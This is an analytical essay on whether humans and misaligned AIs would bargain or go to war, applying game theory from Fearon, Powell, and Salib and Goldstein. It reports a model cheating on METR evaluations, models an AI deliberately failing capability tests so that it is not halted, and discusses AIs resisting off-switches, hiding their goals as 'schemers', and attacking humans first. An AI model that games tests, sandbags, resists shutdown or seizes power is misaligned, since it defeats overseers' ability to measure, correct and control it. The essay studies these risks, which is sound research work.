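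These are reasons for uncertainty, which Goldstein distinguishes from disagreement. Humans and AIs who are equally unsure could still agree on one side's chance of victory, such as 60%, and bargain on that basis. He adds three reasons why their estimates might differ. First, AIs and humans may analyse the same data in different ways. Second, both sides have an incentive to bluff, and bluffing works better when the truth is hard to check. Third, humans may be overconfident, because many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents and may think of them as docile servants. Leaders who thought this way would put their own chance of victory at 100% and would not see AIs as parties to bargain with.

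The last reason supports Dai's argument most, because it predicts the direction of the error. But it is a conjecture about how leaders will think once they have seen much more capable AI. A government facing AIs strong enough to fight a war would already have some evidence that they were not docile.

### How well could testers measure AI strength in 2026?

Tests carried out in 2026 support Goldstein's claim that AI capabilities are hard to measure. METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that the system can complete half of the time. METR (2026) ran into trouble when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the system cheated on some of the tasks. The result depended on what the testers did with those attempts:

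| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

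The difficulty extended beyond one system. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. The systems did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. When the systems designed new tests of AI, for example, METR's staff found none of them useful. Planning a war would also require a great deal of judgement, so a high score on tasks with checkable answers could give a misleading impression of military strength.

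Outside analysts disagree with such measurements too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of error could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. People who agree about how fast AI is improving can therefore still disagree about how capable it is now.

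These results are good evidence of uncertainty but weaker evidence for war, partly because a time horizon does not measure the chance of victory. They also do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol knows its own abilities better than METR does. If it doesn't, it has no private information about them. METR showed none of the overconfidence that Goldstein fears. It published three conflicting figures and warned against relying on any of them, though political and military leaders might be less careful.

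### Can an AI prove how strong it is?

If private information is the problem, the obvious solution is to share it. An AI could demonstrate its abilities or let the other side inspect how it works. The two sides could also simulate the war and divide the resources according to the result.

In some conditions, humans can learn how strong an AI is simply because the AI is able to prove it. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5, and the AI can prove which. If it says nothing, humans will assume the average, 0.7, so an AI with a chance of 0.9 will prove its strength to get a better deal. Humans will then assume that a silent AI has an average chance of 0.6, which gives an AI with a chance of 0.7 a reason to prove its strength too. Only the weakest AI gains nothing from proof, so humans can infer from an AI's silence that its chance is 0.5. Economists call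 this process unravelling.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports arguments that AI systems might find this kind of disclosure easier than humans do, because they consist of code that another machine can read. Cryptography could help verify what they reveal, and so could interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside an AI. Clifton suggests that AIs could make copies of themselves that inspect one another and send back only the information needed for a deal.

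Clifton also explains why disclosure might fail. An AI may be unable to prove what it knows. Its willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that discovering it would require resource-intensive simulations of what the AI would do, and the other side might not be able to tell whether the AI had revealed its real information. Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make themselves transparent. Even if they could do both, redesigning themselves might take so long that a rival would get ahead.

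An AI may also be able to prove its strength but have good reason not to, because doing so can destroy its advantage. For example, if it could win by exploiting a flaw in the power grid, showing this to humans would let them repair the flaw.

Something similar happened between companies in 2026, when Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. A trusted inspector can make disclosure less damaging in this way, but it is unclear who could do this between humans and AIs. A human inspector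 might not understand the evidence, and the humans might not trust an AI inspector.

Clifton proposes conditional disclosure as a solution to the problem of dangerous secrets. One side reveals its strength and the secret technology behind it only after the other has committed not to use the secret against it. They then settle the dispute with a lottery that matches each side's true odds of winning a conflict. If both sides can make and verify such commitments, there is always an equilibrium in which they avoid a costly conflict, so if a side does not disclose, conditional disclosure must not have been feasible.

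A simulated war faces some of the same obstacles. The two sides would have to agree on how to model the fighting, and if they disagree about what decides wars, they will disagree about the model. They would also have to include their secret weapons for the result to be accurate. A real war over a small part of the resources, say 1%, wouldn't require them to agree on a model, but both sides might save their best weapons for a war over the rest. More fundamentally, sides that lack the information to bargain may also lack the information to agree on a test. The stronger side would gain from an accurate simulation, but the weaker side may prefer to leave the other uncertain about their relative strength.

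These solutions are more promising for conflicts between AIs, Clifton's main subject, than for conflicts between AIs and humans. Humans cannot copy themselves for inspection or prove what they would do in a crisis, and they may be unable to understand an AI's workings even if it hides nothing. Conditional disclosure would also require the AIs to trust a human promise. A government that had just learned how the AIs planned to win would be strongly tempted to fix the weakness their plan relied on and then refuse the lottery.

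## When does distrust of future behaviour lead to war?

Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Missing information doesn't explain wars this long well, because, as Powell notes, citing Fearon, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite accurately after a few years of an insurgency. Powell suggests that a commitment problem prevents them from settling: one side expects the other to break the deal later. Dai suspected that commitment problems were a likelier cause of war with AIs than mistaken beliefs about who would win.

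### How war can start when nobody is hiding anything

Suppose humans and an AI side have a pot worth 1 to divide in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both pots, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The AI side currently has a 20% chance of winning. Both sides know this chance and how much it will rise before the second period.

If the humans fight now, they expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period, or 1.4 in total. The most they can get from peace depends on how strong the AIs will become. The AIs can offer them the whole pot in the first period, but in the second they will not accept less than they would expect from a war at that point. If the AIs' chance of winning has risen to 90% by then, they would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war, which leaves the humans at most 0.2. Peace is then worth at most 1.2 to the humans, so they fight now.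 If the AIs' chance rises only to 50%, they will accept 0.4, and peace can be worth up to 1.6 to the humans, so the two sides can settle.

| AIs' chance of winning in period 2 | Least the AIs will accept in period 2 | Most the humans can get from peace | What the humans expect from fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Settlement |
| 70% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Humans are indifferent |
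| 90% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | War |

The war in the last row is wasteful for both sides. The AIs expect a total of only 0.2 from it. If the humans took all of the first pot and half of the second, they would get 1.5 and the AIs would get 0.5, which is better for both than fighting. But in the second period the AIs could expect 0.8 from a war, so they would no longer accept 0.5. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that the rising side would like to guarantee its future restraint and the declining side would like to accept, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side became dominant.

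This is called a preventive war, and the declining side starts it, which in this example is the humans. The AIs have good reason to wait, because their chances of winning are poor now and will soon be excellent. Goldstein notes that a rising side might foresee the attack and strike first, but here the AIs would gain nothing by doing so unless surprise improved their 20% chance.

### How large and how fast must the shift be?

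We can generalize the example by comparing peace and war one period at a time. Let *p* be the AIs' current chance of winning, *s* how much it will rise, and *a* and *b* the costs of war per period to the AIs and the humans. Suppose *n* more periods follow the rise.

In the first period, peace can give the humans the whole pot, while war gives them 1 − *p* − *b*. Peace is therefore better for them by up to *p* + *b*. In each later period, peace gives them at most 1 − *p* − *s* + *a*, while having won or lost the early war gives them 1 − *p* − *b* on average. Peace is therefore worse for them by at least *s* − *a* − *b*. They will fight if the later losses add up to more than the early gain:

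*n*(*s* − *a* − *b*) > *p* + *b*, or equivalently *s* > *a* + *b* + (*p* + *b*)/*n*.

With one later period and the numbers above, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which matches the middle row of the table. With ten later periods it falls to 0.23, because one period's pot cannot make up for losses in ten later ones. Even the rise from 20% to 50%, which allowed peace in the original example, leads to war if more than three periods follow it. As the number of later periods grows, the threshold approaches *a* + *b*, the total loss from war per period.

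Powell reaches the same kind of result for sides that care a great deal about the future. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits in his model, the declining side fights when its opponent's power rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. He finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars, and also uses it to explain the danger of first-strike advantages. A side that opens talks instead of attacking gives its opponent a chance to attack first, so talking shifts power to the opponent.

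The speed of the rise matters because a slow rise leaves more time to compensate the declining side. Suppose there are eight periods and the AIs' chance of winning rises from 20% to 90%. Fighting at the start is worth 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 to the humans. If the whole rise happens after the first period, peace gives them at most 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so they fight. If the chance instead rises by 10 points each period, the humans can have the whole pot for four periods and then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 6, so they prefer peace. The AIs accept this because at every stage they get at least as much as they would expect from fighting.

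This works only if the rise is slow compared with how far ahead the humans look. If another twenty periods followed with the AIs at 90%, fighting at the start would be worth 19.6 to the humans and peace at most 12. The humans would therefore fight, even though the AIs' power was growing gradually. A government that thinks mainly about the next few years might accept a shift that a government planning for later generations would go to war to prevent.

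Historians have offered many examples of preventive motives. Goldstein cites scholars who think that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing relatively stronger. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein also draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that leaders treat the speed of a rival's growth as a sign of how far it will go, and that rapid growth leaves them less time to find allies or reach an understanding. These cases show that the motive is real, but they are little help in estimating how often it leads to war, since nobody lists the power shifts that passed without one. A declining side also does not always need a full-scale war to stop a shift. The Israeli attack was a single air raid on the source of the expected growth.

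The simple example assumes that the AIs will use all the bargaining power they acquire. Goldstein mentions that, according to power transition theory, a rising side has less reason to demand new arrangements if it is content with the existing ones, for example because it profits from trade with the declining side. If the humans had good reason to think the AIs would demand less than their power allowed, they could expect more from peace.

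### When the concession itself shifts power

In the cases discussed so far, the AIs grow stronger whatever the two sides agree. But some concessions, like the islands that the Soviet Union demanded from Finland, themselves strengthen the side that receives them.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem as two states bargaining repeatedly over territory. In each period one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on how much territory each state held in the previous period. Fearon proved that the two states never fight as long as small transfers of territory change the odds only slightly. In that case the second state makes concessions even though each one makes the next demand harder to resist.

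The demanding state can always ask for a piece of territory so small that its opponent would rather give it up than fight. Suppose that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that war would cost the second state one period's income from the entire territory, and that both states value next period's income at 90% of this period's. The first state then takes 1% of the territory per period. Starting from an even division, it would have everything after about fifty periods, without a war. If territory had no effect on power, the first state would take 10% at once and then stop. Fear of future demands therefore makes the second state concede less at a time, but does not lead it to fight.

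Whether the demands ever stop depends on how much a small gain improves a state's chances of winning a war. If it improves them greatly, the state that starts out weaker ends up with little or nothing. If it improves them less, the two states usually reach a roughly equal division and stay there. Fearon's result is therefore reassuring about the risk of war but much less so about human survival, because humans who bargained with AIs under the first condition could lose nearly everything without a war.

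War becomes possible again if a small concession produces a jump in the recipient's power. Fearon imagines two states separated by a river that protects both capitals. A state that lets its rival gain a foothold on its side of the river may soon lose everything, so it might fight over a strip of land of little value in itself. A similar problem arises if the sides can only make concessions in fixed steps. In both cases, war also requires that one side is dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than live with the present division forever.

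Powell thinks Fearon's model overstates how easily such wars start. In that model war causes a one-off loss, which becomes negligible to a state that cares about the distant future, so a jump of any size in the odds of winning can cause war. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys part of the benefits. If it destroys a fifth, and the satisfied side makes the offers, the odds have to jump by at least 25 percentage points to cause war. If the dissatisfied side makes the offers, a small jump can still cause war, because that side will keep the whole benefit of its new strength.

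Goldstein gives two examples of stakes like these between humans and AIs. The first is an off-switch. Instrumental convergence gives AIs a reason to resist one, and an AI side that accepted it would become much weaker. The second is a right to self-improvement. AIs would want to become more capable, and humans might want to stop them. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AIs.

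Fearon's result suggests that this is too pessimistic. Two sides can bargain over limited shifts in power, provided that each step is small and both can see how large it is. For instance, humans and AIs could agree on a yearly allowance of computing power for training and review it each year. The main danger would be an allowance that looked small but produced a sudden leap in ability.

An off-switch is harder to divide into small steps. Suppose an AI side would have a 60% chance of winning a war without a switch and a 5% chance with one. Accepting the switch would lower its chance by 55 percentage points in one step, and the AI would then depend on the humans' promise not to use the switch to extract everything else. The two sides might make the step smaller with a switch that covered only some data centres, or that worked only if several independent parties agreed to use it. But each compromise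 would weaken the protection humans want against an AI that breaks its word.

Goldstein also cites Fearon's paper to argue that sudden jumps in AI capability are especially dangerous, since rational sides may be able to bargain through gradual change. The conclusion is reasonable, but Fearon proved the result for shifts in power caused by concessions. Better chips or training methods would make AIs stronger without any concession from humans. The eight-period example applies to that kind of growth, and even a gradual rise can lead to war if enough of the future comes after it.

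### How fast is AI power growing?

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power towards AIs, using evidence from 2017 to 2024. The first is scaling laws. Each tenfold increase in the data and computing power used to train a language model makes it predict text more accurately by a predictable amount, and companies have strong financial reasons to keep paying for more. The second is emergent capabilities. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that models sometimes went from failing a task almost completely to performing well as training increased. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up progress by helping to build better AI.

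The evidence for sudden jumps is open to dispute, because a jump in a test score can come from steady progress. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system fails the task if it gets any of them wrong. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. But a plan to seize a power grid also has many steps that all have to work, so steady improvement in an AI's skills could still produce a sudden improvement in its chance of winning.

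The 2026 measurements in the previous section suggest that progress is fast and may be accelerating. However, METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic is wide, and Naam doubts that benchmark gains carry over fully to real work.

None of these measurements tells us how fast the AIs' chance of winning a war is rising. The commitment problem depends on that chance, and the same growth in capability can change it slowly or abruptly. Fearon uses a family of formulas to describe how resources translate into odds of victory. In the simplest, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. In a more sensitive one, the odds depend on the cube of the ratio between their strengths. If the AI side's strength keeps doubling while human strength stays the same, the two formulas give very different results:

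| AI strength compared with human strength | AIs' chance of winning, simplest formula | AIs' chance of winning, sensitive formula |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% | 2% |
| One half | 33% | 11% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 67% | 89% |
| Four times | 80% | 98% |

In the simplest formula, a doubling adds at most 17 points. In the sensitive one, the doubling that reaches equality and the doubling that starts from it add 39 points each. Nobody knows which formula better describes a war between humans and AIs, or whether either describes it well.

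The table also holds human strength constant. Companies normally build better AI systems for human customers, including armies and security services, so progress in AI makes humans stronger too, as long as those systems do what people ask. The balance shifts towards misaligned AIs only to the extent that they control the new capability. Benchmark scores could therefore rise rapidly while the AIs' chance of winning rises slowly or not at all. That chance could also rise very fast if systems that people had relied on for defence changed sides.

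### Could humans stop the shift without fighting?

In the two-period example, the humans can only fight or let the AIs grow stronger. If the humans could freeze the AIs' chance of winning at 20%, they would not need a war. The AIs would insist on only 0.1 per period, and the humans could get up to 0.9 per period, or 1.8 in total, compared with 1.4 from fighting. Goldstein recommends such measures, including limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and on using AI systems to improve AI systems.

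The AIs might even prefer a limit on their power to an unrestrained rise that provokes an attack. If they agreed to stop at a 50% chance of winning a war, the humans would settle and the AIs could expect at least 0.4 in total, twice what they would expect from a war now. But they would have to accept a limit they could not secretly exceed, which leads back to the argument over self-improvement.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* uses a two-period model to examine when humans would halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they halt it after the first period, both sides keep what they already have. If the transition continues, the two sides make a new agreement under the new balance of power. Humans halt if they expect that agreement to leave them worse off. If they halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they also halt at every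 higher level. The same is true of the harm that a breakdown in bargaining would do to humans.

Halting can waste a great deal even though nobody fights. Suppose the existing arrangement gives each side 5 units. Continuing would produce 100 units, but the stronger AI would leave humans only 3, so the humans halt. Both sides would be better off if they continued and humans received 10. If the AI could commit in the first period to the humans' share in the second, humans would never halt when continuing could have benefited both sides. The logic is the same as in preventive war, except that humans respond by halting instead of attacking. This suggests that distrust of a rising AI need not lead to violence while humans can still stop its rise. If the AI can resist, however, an attempt to halt it could itself lead to war.

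An AI that cared enough about humans would not need to bind itself, because it would choose to leave them an acceptable share. The paper calculates how much care this takes if the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power. Suppose that when humans have just that share, one more unit of resources is worth nine times as much to the AI's own goal as to human welfare. The AI must then give human welfare at least 90% of the weight in its decisions.

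In the paper's worked example, humans wastefully halt in most possible futures if the AI does not care about them at all, and in even more if it cares moderately. The moderately caring AI treats humans better in the first period, which gives them more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halting disappears only above a threshold close to complete alignment. These results depend on the model's units and formulas, so they are not estimates for real systems.

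Distrust about the future also creates an information problem in the present, because humans need to know when to halt. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A capable AI that wants the transition to continue then has a reason to do badly on tests deliberately. In the model, it hides its ability if what it loses by hiding is less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance that testers fail to notice. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and testers catch 30% of such attempts, it will hide its ability if it loses less than 7 by doing so.

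In the model, all highly capable AIs hide their abilities, whatever their goals, as long as such AIs are not too common. Even an AI that cares about humans may do this, because it expects good results if humans do not halt. In this model, concealment is therefore not evidence of bad intentions, and a poor test result is not evidence of weakness. The paper concludes that humans should not base the decision to halt on capability alone. This complicates the idea that better tests would prevent war, because AIs have a reason to fail any test that can trigger a shutdown.

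### What would a working guarantee have to do?

Dai's condition for peace was an arrangement that both sides trust and that leaves both better off than war would. The two-period example, in which the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%, shows how hard these requirements are to meet.

A war would cost the two sides 0.4 in total, or 0.1 for each side in each period. A guarantee is worth having only if the inspections, safeguards and other measures needed to make it work cost less than 0.4 in total. If they cost 0.5, no division of what remains would leave both sides better off than war, even if the guarantee worked perfectly.

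Powell gives a historical example of this worry. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of being permanently ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union. He feared that the cost, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and that the United States might have to consider starting the war at the best available moment. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he worried about what it would cost to maintain. The United States kept paying and did not attack before the Soviet Union built a large nuclear force, so even a major shift in power and expensive deterrence together do not always produce a preventive war.

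The humans can accept a deal without fully trusting the AIs to keep it, and the more harm a war would do them, the weaker the guarantee can be. Suppose the AIs promise the humans the whole first pot and 0.7 of the second, and a broken promise would leave the humans with nothing in the second period. The humans expect 1.4 from fighting, so they will take the deal if they think there is more than a 57% chance that the guarantee will hold. If they would lose 0.3 per period from war instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth only 1.0, the same as the first pot alone, and they would hardly need a guarantee at all.

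Dai worries that humans might mistake a sound guarantee for a trick. The AIs would need assurances too, because they would be giving up the first pot while they were weak, and the humans could take it and then attack anyway. The AIs would therefore have reason to reject a guarantee that protected only the humans.

One possible solution is a device that punishes betrayal, though the punishment would not have to be disastrous. To match the 1.4 they expect from war, the humans need 0.4 of the second pot, so the AIs would have to accept 0.6 when they could expect 0.8 from fighting. A device that reliably took another 0.2 from the AIs if they attacked would close the gap. For instance, humans might keep the ability to disable some of the data centres that the AIs depend on. Another proposal is to give AIs legal rights that they would lose by attacking.

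The hard part is keeping the device working after the AIs become stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* notes that it must bind a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. The two sides also have to bargain over the device's terms, so humans will get worse terms if they wait until AIs are powerful. The paper therefore recommends building such devices while humans can still halt the transition. If humans controlled a device completely, the AIs would have to trust them not to use it for extortion, as with an off-switch.

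Another reply to the commitment problem is that there may be no single rising side. If thousands of AI systems belong to rival companies and governments, progress in AI makes many parties stronger at once, and most of them may have more to fear from each other than from humanity. The AIs' chance of winning a war against humans would then be much lower than their combined strength suggests. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs, which might find it harder to act together. He uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate.

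However, AIs with separate owners may share interests. Copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party even when different people use them. Humans would also have to consider whether AIs that are divided today will stay divided. If the AIs could form an alliance quickly, that would be the kind of sudden shift in power that makes preventive war attractive, and no individual AI could promise that the others would not join one.

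## Is attack the best move where no deal can be enforced?

Current law provides almost no way to enforce a bargain between humans and an AI. An AI system is the property of the company that made it, so it cannot sue over a broken promise, and its owner can delete it at will. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, the philosopher who applied the bargaining model to AI, conclude that rational humans and AIs in this position would try to defeat each other permanently, even though both would be better off at peace.

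### A game without courts

Their game has two players, "humans" and "AIs", and each can either attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything meant to stop the other side from pursuing its goals for good. For humans, this includes switching an AI off, retraining it or bringing it under total control. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
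| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever the humans do, and because the payoffs are symmetrical, the same is true of the humans. So both attack, and each gets a third of what it would have had if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

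In the bargaining model, war happens only if one of its assumptions fails. In this game, both sides know all the payoffs and reason correctly, and mutual attack is still the only stable outcome.

Salib and Goldstein base the payoffs on the incentives of AI companies. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would rather have a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist. If it does resist, governments would probably side with the company. The company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

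This makes it plausible that both sides would be tempted to attack, but the prediction depends on how large the temptation is. Salib and Goldstein accept that one could model the situation as a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it is not evidence that humans and AIs will face a prisoner's dilemma. In the abstract of an earlier draft, they wrote that humans and AIs "will be trapped" in the dilemma by default, which they changed to "will likely be trapped" in the 2026 version.

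By "default", Salib and Goldstein mean what would happen under today's law, which a legislature could change. This may be why Barnett, who had rejected the word in April 2024, could share their draft that August and write that it matched many of his own thoughts about AI governance.

An attack in this game also doesn't have to lead to war. If humans switch off an AI before it can respond, they have attacked it without any fighting. The game predicts that each side will try to disable the other, but war follows only if neither succeeds quickly.

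### How large must the advantage of striking first be?

No division of the resources would leave both sides without a reason to attack. Peace is worth 6,000 in total and mutual attack leaves each side with 1,000, so both would prefer many possible divisions to mutual attack. But either side could get 5,000 by attacking while the other kept the agreement. Each would need at least 5,000 to have no reason to attack, and 6,000 is not enough to give both that much. Salib and Goldstein argue that a contract not to fight would not help, because the victor would leave no working court in which to sue.

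This is an extreme case of the first-strike advantage that Fearon described. We can work out how large the advantage has to be. Let A's chance of winning be *f* if A strikes first and *g* if B does, with *a* and *b* again standing for the costs of war. A then needs at least *f* − *a* and B will concede at most *g* + *b*, so a division can satisfy both if

*f* − *g* ≤ *a* + *b*.

The two sides can keep the peace without enforcement as long as striking first changes the chance of winning by no more than the share of the pot that war would destroy. If striking first raises A's chance from 45% to 55%, losing a sixth of the pot to war is enough to deter both sides. In the table above, a one-sided attack also destroys a sixth of the pot, but striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0% to 100%, so the loss is too small to deter an attack.

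The choice between the two models therefore depends largely on whether a surprise attack could leave the other side unable to retaliate. Suppose that a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, a failed one is worth nothing, and peace is worth 3,000. Attacking a side that is holding back is then better than peace only if the chance of success is above 60%. Humans might not be that confident of shutting down an AI that had already copied itself to computers in many countries, and an AI might not be that confident of disabling every government and army at once. Salib and Goldstein argue that fear of retaliation would lead an attacker to aim for total victory, since an AI that killed only one chief executive would face a much larger coalition. But if the victim could probably still retaliate after the first attack, that is also a reason not to attack at all.

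These are questions about particular systems: where their copies run, how quickly humans could shut down data centres, whether armies and power grids depend on the same AIs, and how much warning either side would get. The answers could also differ between the two sides. Humans can switch off a weak AI at little risk, but that AI would have almost no chance of defeating humans.

### Can trade make peace worth more than attack?

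Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish AIs would have little effect, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little to lose.

The other remedy is to give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. In one example, humans still make the AIs work mostly for human purposes but treat them better. The AIs get 1,500 from obeying, which is more than the 1,000 they would get from rebelling, and the humans get 3,500. This is stable only because a one-sided attack was worth 5,000 in the original game, which left that much to share. If such an attack had been worth 3,999, humans would still need more than 3,000 and AIs more than 1,000, so no protections could satisfy both. The humans would also have a reason to withdraw the protections later, because every improvement for the AIs leaves the humans with less.

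Instead, the two authors propose giving AIs some of the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Without a court, even this small trade is a prisoner's dilemma, because whoever receives the goods first gains by giving nothing in return. A court removes that temptation by making defaulters pay. It could easily enforce a contract for a vaccine, although it could not enforce a promise never to start a war.

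In the example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack. Trade can then continue to create wealth, whereas an attack ends trade.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing a future gain less than a present one. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is too optimistic. If a side values each trade 1% less than the one before, all the trades it could ever make are worth only 300 in total, compared with 5,000 from an attack.

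Whether peace is better than attack depends on how much trade takes place before the future loses most of its value. With one trade a day and a discount of 5% a year, permanent trade is worth about 21,000, so peace is much better than attack. If an AI also thinks there is a 20% chance each year that trade will end, perhaps because humans will replace it, the value falls to about 4,000 and attack is tempting again.

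Two other assumptions in the model also favour peace. First, an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if war wiped out everything it had earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, only the loss of future trade would deter it. Second, the prize never grows, although a victorious AI could put the resources it seized to productive use.

Peace therefore depends on both sides expecting trade to continue. If they knew when it would end, each would want to attack shortly before then, and earlier still to strike before the other did. Repeating this reasoning, both would conclude that they should attack immediately. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end.

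Trade will last only while humans have something to sell. The authors respond by appealing to comparative advantage. An AI that is better than humans at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers, because it could use its own computing power for something more valuable. This works if the AI is short of computer chips, but it can fail if the AI is short of energy, because humans need energy to survive but don't need chips. The authors admit that their remedy would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from humans and could defeat them while losing almost nothing.

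They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Barbieri and Schneider's 1999 review lists about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence that trade helps, but none of these groups expected the other to become far more capable than itself within a few years.

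Property rights could also backfire if AIs used their wealth to buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. They acknowledge that a delayed war could be much worse for humans, so they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also deny AIs the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. But their claim that rights would not make war more likely depends on humans and AIs being in a prisoner's dilemma. If a surprise attack is already too risky to tempt either side, peace is possible without rights, and granting them might only make the AIs stronger.

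### When peace and war are both stable

Even if trade makes peace more valuable than attack, war remains a stable outcome. Each side prefers to trade if it expects the other to trade, but a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so it should attack too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

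Whether a side does better by trading or attacking depends on how likely the other side is to hold back. Let *q* be that probability and *V* the value of lasting trade. Trading is worth *qV* on average and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better if *q* is greater than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

| Value of lasting trade to each side | Confidence needed to choose peace |
|---|---|
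| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 7,000 | 33% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

Trade that is only slightly better than a successful attack is therefore not enough to prevent one. At 5,001, the total reached after 1,667 trades, a side that sees even a 1% chance of the other attacking does better by attacking first.

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than this, and argue that a standard criterion called risk dominance then favours peace. In a symmetrical game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher average payoff if the other side is equally likely to choose peace or attack. With the payoffs above, peace is risk-dominant only if trade is worth more than 6,000. In the three-round example in their appendix, peace and attack tie with an average of 6 each, although they describe peace as the risk-dominant outcome. More rounds of trade would break the tie in favour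 of peace.

They suggest that humans could build confidence by granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, and argue that this carries little risk because humans would override the rights if AIs did something frightening. Paying a weak AI is costly, since humans could simply make it work for them, so it suggests that humans mean to cooperate. But their readiness to override the rights weakens this signal, because AIs have less reason to rely on rights that humans can easily take back in a crisis, when trust matters most.

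### Could humans pay early AIs to cooperate?

Some proposals would offer AIs a deal without waiting for general legal reform. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests humans could respond to signs of misalignment by giving AIs the autonomy they ask for. The long-term aim is to bring AIs into the legal system, with rights such as the right to own themselves and to make contracts. The post admits this appears risky.

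Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has considered deals with early "schemers", AIs that hide their real goals from the people who train them. Humans might offer such an AI money or computing power in return for honest work or a warning about how dangerous its successors will be.

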